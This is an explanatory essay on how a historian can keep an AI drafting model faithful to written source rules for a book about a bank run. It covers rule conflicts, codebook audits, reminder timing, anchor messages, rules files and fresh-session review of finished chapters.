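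If the model silently keeps to R4, chapter nine still reports the vote without a reason. Before the letter turned up, readers could correctly infer from this omission that no source gave one. Now the same omission would mislead them, because the letter does give a reason.

The model also has only a weak justification for silently adding the motive. The letter is one man's account, written long afterwards, and he may have wanted to shift the blame to his colleagues. Making the reader wait for the motive harms nobody, so a developer's safety rules give the model no grounds to override R4.

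The model can ask the historian in one message. It can explain that the letter is admissible under R2 but not under R4, then offer to quote it in a later chapter or to add an exception to R4 for participants' later testimony. If the historian chooses the exception, someone should write it into the rules, or the model may undo it in the next session.

If the model can't ask, for example because it is drafting three chapters overnight, it should keep R4, leave the letter out, and say so at the top of the draft. OpenAI's principles for agents favour reversible actions, and adding a quotation in the morning is much easier than removing a motive on which two later chapters already depend.

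### An accurate chapter that misleads

Suppose also that on Tuesday the cashier told the queue the vault held sixty thousand pounds, and that an inquiry a year later found it had held nine thousand. Under R1 and R4, chapter three includes the cashier's statement and leaves out the inquiry. Every sentence is accurate, but many readers will conclude that the bank was sound.

Whether this is a fault depends on what else the reader sees. If chapter eleven covers the inquiry, the reader spends eight chapters knowing only what a depositor could know, which is the purpose of R4. If a magazine prints chapter three alone, its readers never learn that the figure was wrong.

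An appeal to honesty doesn't settle whether the model should override the framework in the magazine version, because critics can call almost any history misleading. Collingwood might call the whole book misleading because it reports a vote without the thought behind it, and Rosenberg would say the same of a book that supplied the thought. If a model could set a framework aside whenever it judged the result misleading, it could replace any framework with its own preferred kind of history.

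A narrower test is whether a reader who knew the rules would still form a false belief. Readers of a preface that lists R1 to R4 would know that a missing motive only means a missing record, but not that the cashier's figure was false. The model should therefore object to the magazine version and propose a one-line note about the inquiry. If the historian refuses, the model can accept that without deceiving anyone, because the historian already knows about the inquiry. The historian may also have a good reason to refuse, such as a sequel in the next issue.

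The model should weigh the agreement differently if readers could lose something by believing the account. Suppose the bank were still open and its directors wanted the same chapter for a brochure aimed at savers. Following R4 would then hide a fact that directly affects those savers' money, and the model should refuse to write the brochure unless it includes the inquiry's figure. It should refuse openly, so that the user can dispute the decision, rather than slip an extra sentence into the text.

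## What helps a framework last?

A rule can fail because the model doesn't follow it or because it lacks the detail to settle the case. Rewriting the rule helps only with the second problem. A historian who finds "refused to open the books" in chapter seven has to work out which problem caused it before changing R2.

### Finding the fault in the rules

Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose a codebook audit to separate the two. One test case is Tom Hunter's codebook for statements about the outcomes of European Council summits. Coders decide whether a speaker is claiming credit, sharing it, shifting blame or only describing what happened. Hunter's coders reached an agreement of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, but independent coders using the published text reached about 0.43.

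Both figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha:

*α* = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

If two coders would disagree on half of the statements by chance alone, a score of 0.78 means they disagree on 11 percent, and a score of 0.43 means they disagree on about 28.5 percent. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) lists the usual thresholds, under which 0.80 or more is reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 is tentative, and anything lower is unreliable.

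Tai and Li suggest that Hunter's team shared conventions that weren't in the text. The independent coders may also have been less careful, so the gap doesn't measure those conventions exactly. But a historian and a model develop similar conventions when they discuss "refused" or "clutched", and a new session that starts with only R1 to R4 lacks them.

People can write some of this shared practice down. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the codebook for one of their 14 studies, agreement among the three of them rose from 0.27 to 0.64. They had written the new version and had already labelled the same texts, so part of the gain may have come from working together. But several models that received only the written codebook also reached 0.54 to 0.64 agreement with them. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the new version, which was longer.

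A historian who tests R2 with a colleague should report the percentage of agreement alongside alpha, because breaches of R2 will probably be rare. In four of the 14 studies, the coders agreed on more than 85 percent of texts but had an alpha below 0.45, partly because the category was rare.

The audit has five steps.

1. Have the model label texts that people have already labelled, and find the category with the worst or most lopsided errors.
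2. See which other categories the model confuses with it.
3. Read five to ten of the confused texts and decide what caused the errors.
4. Rewrite only the entries that caused errors, one at a time, and log each change.
5. Compare the old and new versions on held-out data, meaning texts that played no part in the revision.

Tai and Li ran the audit with Llama-3.3-70B on Hunter's codebook and the codebook for political violence in Pakistan. On the Pakistan codebook, the model did worst on the "Other" category, labelling 30 percent of those reports as assassinations. The definition of assassination required deliberate targeting, but a note below it applied the label to any body found with bullet wounds. Tai and Li changed the note to require evidence that someone had singled out the victim. They also gave "Other", which had been defined as whatever didn't fit elsewhere, a new definition with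 two stated conditions.

A clearer rule can fix one error and worsen another. On 1,045 held-out reports, F1 rose from 0.429 to 0.535 for "Other" and from 0.725 to 0.771 for riots, although nobody had edited the riots entry. The average over all 12 categories barely moved, from 0.731 to 0.734, and the model found 26 percent of the government attacks on civilians, down from 33 percent.

Hunter's codebook had two conflicting rules for statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do. Resolving the conflict raised F1 for shared credit from 0.589 to 0.653 on held-out statements. Tai and Li wrote a further clarification to suit a second model, Gemma-4-31B, which helped Gemma but lowered Llama's average F1 by 0.035. A historian who changes models halfway through the book should therefore test the rules again.

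These gains show that a model could reproduce the existing labels more easily. As Tai and Li point out, the gains don't show that the new rules are better definitions, and no independent human coders have tried the rules. Labelling a report is also much easier than writing a chapter. The third step applies best to a chapter, because the historian can sort faults in a draft in the same way.

| What the historian finds | Cause | Remedy |
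|---|---|---|
| "Terrified depositors crowded the counter" | The model broke a clear rule | Correct the sentence and leave R2 alone |
| "The directors refused to open the books", when no source records a request | R2 doesn't mention verbs that imply a will | Add that "refused" needs a recorded request |
| The historian cut "clutched" from chapter three but kept it in chapter five | The historian's own marking is inconsistent | Choose one and correct the other chapter |
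| A director explains the closure in a letter eleven years later | The framework needs a new decision | Decide whether later testimony counts |

### When to remind a model, and what to say

Leins and colleagues tested the timing of reminders separately from their content in conversations with simulated students. Some students received reminders after messages 8, 16 and 24. For others, software sent a reminder only when the student's symptom rating had moved about 4.3 points or more from its first value.

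Monitoring the students gave no overall advantage over the fixed schedule. The typical monitored conversation also received more reminders, either four full descriptions or five short ones, compared with three on the schedule. Leins and colleagues suggest that a monitor reacts too late because it responds only after the student has drifted.

The reminder's content mattered more. In another condition, a separate model received the student's full description, the last four messages, and a list of 18 symptoms with their target and current ratings. It wrote two to four sentences to the student on which behaviour to correct.

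| Reminder | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, on schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full description, on schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Specific correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Even with specific corrections, the rating fell by more than a quarter, mostly before the first reminder could have an effect. The 87 percent is also probably inflated, because the model that wrote the corrections worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored. Kruthof's warnings, which also named the broken constraint, clearly helped only one of the four models that received them.

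Still, naming the specific fault ("paragraph six gives the cashier a dread that no source records") is likely to work better than "remember R2". If the historian has no particular fault to report, pasting in all four rules is safer. The milder version of the student was understated, as a behaviorist style is, and with that version the full description slowed the decline but the short reminder had no statistically clear effect.

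The software deleted each reminder after one reply, which may have shortened its effect. Ratings rose by an average of 0.8 points across intervals with a full description and fell by an average of 5.2 across the others, though the others include the steep drop at the start. The historian's rules stay in the conversation, which may help their effect last longer, but Dongre and colleagues also saw drift resume a few turns after some reminders.

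### Would an anchor restore a register the user chose?

In the May 2026 version of *ContextEcho*, Ding and colleagues reported a much stronger result from a single message, which they call an anchor. They tested it on 23 models, late in a real coding session of more than 9,000 turns. By then, many models had left the usual assistant style they were trained to use, and might name a favourite programming language. The anchor, about 80 tokens long, reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and gave one example of a request answered with only a computer command. Nearly every model then scored at or near the maximum of 3 for the usual assistant style.

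The anchor message pushed Claude Sonnet 4.5 well past its normal behaviour. The model scored 0.83 after the coding session and 1.47 after meaningless filler of the same length, but 3.00 with the anchor, probably because the message nearly supplied the answers to questions about favourites. Models that hadn't drifted also rose to the top of the scale. Ding and colleagues therefore describe the anchor as a "generic compliance amplifier" rather than a cure for drift.

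That description is encouraging for the historian, because if an anchor works by making a model comply with its text, it could be written to get a behaviorist account just as well as the default. The researchers also tested the two halves separately and found that each corrected only what it addressed. The sentence about preferences alone corrected the answers about favourites, but the models followed a separate instruction, to reply with one command and no explanation, only about 30 percent of the time. The example alone raised this to about 95 percent but didn't improve the answers about favourites. The one-command rule was a format set by a user, and it went against the models' habit of explaining.

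But a bare command is far easier to copy than the style of an 8,000-word chapter. Training also pushes the model toward the assistant register, and usually not toward a behaviorist account. The simulated students had an assigned character too, and repeating its full description only slowed their decline.

The anchor's effect on Sonnet 4.5 showed no decay over 20 further turns. But those turns were exchanges such as "run the tests" and "done", which are much less likely to change the model's manner than a depositor's diary would be. An anchor made of R2 and one good sentence will probably help with the next few pages, but no one has shown that its effect lasts for a chapter.

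The historian needs no special access to use an anchor. The anchor scored 0.15 to 0.43 points higher in a user message than similar content did in the system prompt, across four Claude models. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) also reports better compliance with reminders in user messages, and recommends placing them just before the point where the model tends to go wrong. For the bank-run book, the reminder would go just before the request for the chapter about the unexplained vote.

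### A protocol for the bank-run book

The historian could combine these remedies in four steps. No one has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restate R2 as a requirement | Inferred from tests of simpler rules | Source notes clutter the draft |
| Have the model reread a rules file before each chapter | Rereading tested on personas and research briefs; inferred for history | A few hundred tokens and a minute per chapter |
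| Check every sentence in a fresh conversation | Fresh review tested; this check untested | About 400 sentences per chapter, plus false alarms |
| Log agreed changes | Untested | A few minutes per change |

The new R2 might read, "Every mental-state verb carries a source." The baker's sentence would become "The baker said that he 'feared for every penny' (constable's notebook, Tuesday)." The source note also gives the model something to copy later, which Gamage considers a possible reason requirements last.

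A program can also find any "feared" or "hoped" that has no source note after it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a tool for programmers that turns written rules into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3 percent with the tool and 67.0 percent when the rules were only in the prompt.

Wording a rule positively may help less than expected. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for answers of an exact length. The models complied 49.5 percent of the time with "Answer using exactly *N* words" and 28.9 percent with "Avoid using any number of words other than *N*". But they complied 50.1 percent of the time with "Do not fail to answer using exactly *N* words", so negative wording doesn't always reduce compliance. In a related test, nine models complied 36.7 percent of the time with a positive sentence that put the number at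 the end, close to the 33.8 percent for the "avoid" version. Keeping the rule short and putting the demand early may matter as much as wording it positively.

Rewording also can't remove the habit that R2 is meant to counter. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models followed coding rules at least 99 percent of the time when the rules matched their habits, and less often when they didn't, no matter how the researchers encoded the rules. The paper suggests turning prohibitions into positive steps but doesn't test this.

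The new R2 also has gaps. It doesn't cover "terrified", which is an adjective. The model could also satisfy it by citing the bank's centenary history, which calls the directors cowards, or by inventing a source. A tighter version would be: "Every word for a thought, feeling or motive is inside a quotation, followed by the speaker and the record." The historian should keep the old prohibition next to it, because "clutched" may pass the new rule and still imply fear.

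The second step is to put R1 to R4 in a file, with the settled cases and one example for each rule, so that they survive word for word if the software summarises the conversation. The model may not open the file unprompted. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a study in which coding agents without a reminder opened a project's policy file in 12 of 347 runs. The historian should therefore paste the rules in or write, "Read the rules file and quote R2 before you start." The quotation shows the model has the text, but DriftBench's checkpoints suggest that returning to the rules helps some models much more than others.

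Research on such files is thin. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) describes the link between a file's instructions and an agent's behaviour as largely unexamined. One experiment with 1,650 Claude Code sessions, also cited in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, found that how the file was organised had no detectable effect, so the historian needn't spend long on headings. Length may matter more. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites an earlier finding that these files raised running costs by more than 20 percent and tended to reduce success on programming tasks.

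For the third step, the historian opens a new conversation and provides the finished chapter, the rules and the minutes, but not the drafting model's assurance that it followed R2. The historian asks the model to go through the chapter sentence by sentence, list every word for a thought, feeling or motive, and copy out the passage that supports it or write "none". The historian can then search the minutes for each copied passage to catch any the model invented.

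*Cross-Context Review* (2026) supports reviewing work in a new session. Models gave better reviews in a new session, where they saw only the finished product, than when they reviewed it repeatedly in the session that produced it. The two kinds of review also differed in language, which may explain part of the gain. But the model has the same defaults in a new session, so it may still accept "the directors naturally turned to article 9" without comment. The historian should read some of the sentences it passed as well as those it flagged.

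The same check can show whether the new R2 works better than the old one. Tai and Li's rule of thumb is to test about 8/*p* cases, where *p* is the share that contains the error. If 2 percent of sentences break R2, the historian would test 400 sentences, or about one chapter for each version. The rule assumes that the new wording fixes every such error and causes no new ones, so the historian will probably need to test more.

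When the check finds a breach, the historian should point out the sentence and have the model correct it in the chapter itself. Otherwise the model may treat the uncorrected sentence as a precedent.

The last step is to log each change. After the discussion of "refused" in week four, an entry might read: "R2. Old rule: doesn't mention 'refused'. New rule: allowed where a source records the request. Reason: saying no to a request is a public act. Recheck chapters two and four." Tai and Li logged their changes in much the same way, along with the error each change was meant to fix.

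The historian has to update the rules file at the same time. In another experiment cited in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Claude Code and Codex CLI followed an outdated instruction file in about 90 percent of choices unless the researchers added a one-sentence fix. Changes made only in conversation are also unreliable. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested models in 50-turn conversations, including some where users added or replaced constraints, and accuracy fell as the conversations grew longer in every set-up. The log should stay out of the drafting conversation, where the model could follow the old wording instead of the new.

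Recording the reason for a rule takes only a sentence, but few people do it. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study of rule files for coding agents in which 74 percent of the instructions gave no reason. A recorded reason for allowing "refused" might help the AI decide in a later session whether to allow "declined", though that is a guess.

If the historian has time for only one of the four steps, it should be the fresh check. The other three may make a breach less likely, but only the fresh check can find a "terrified" already in the chapter.
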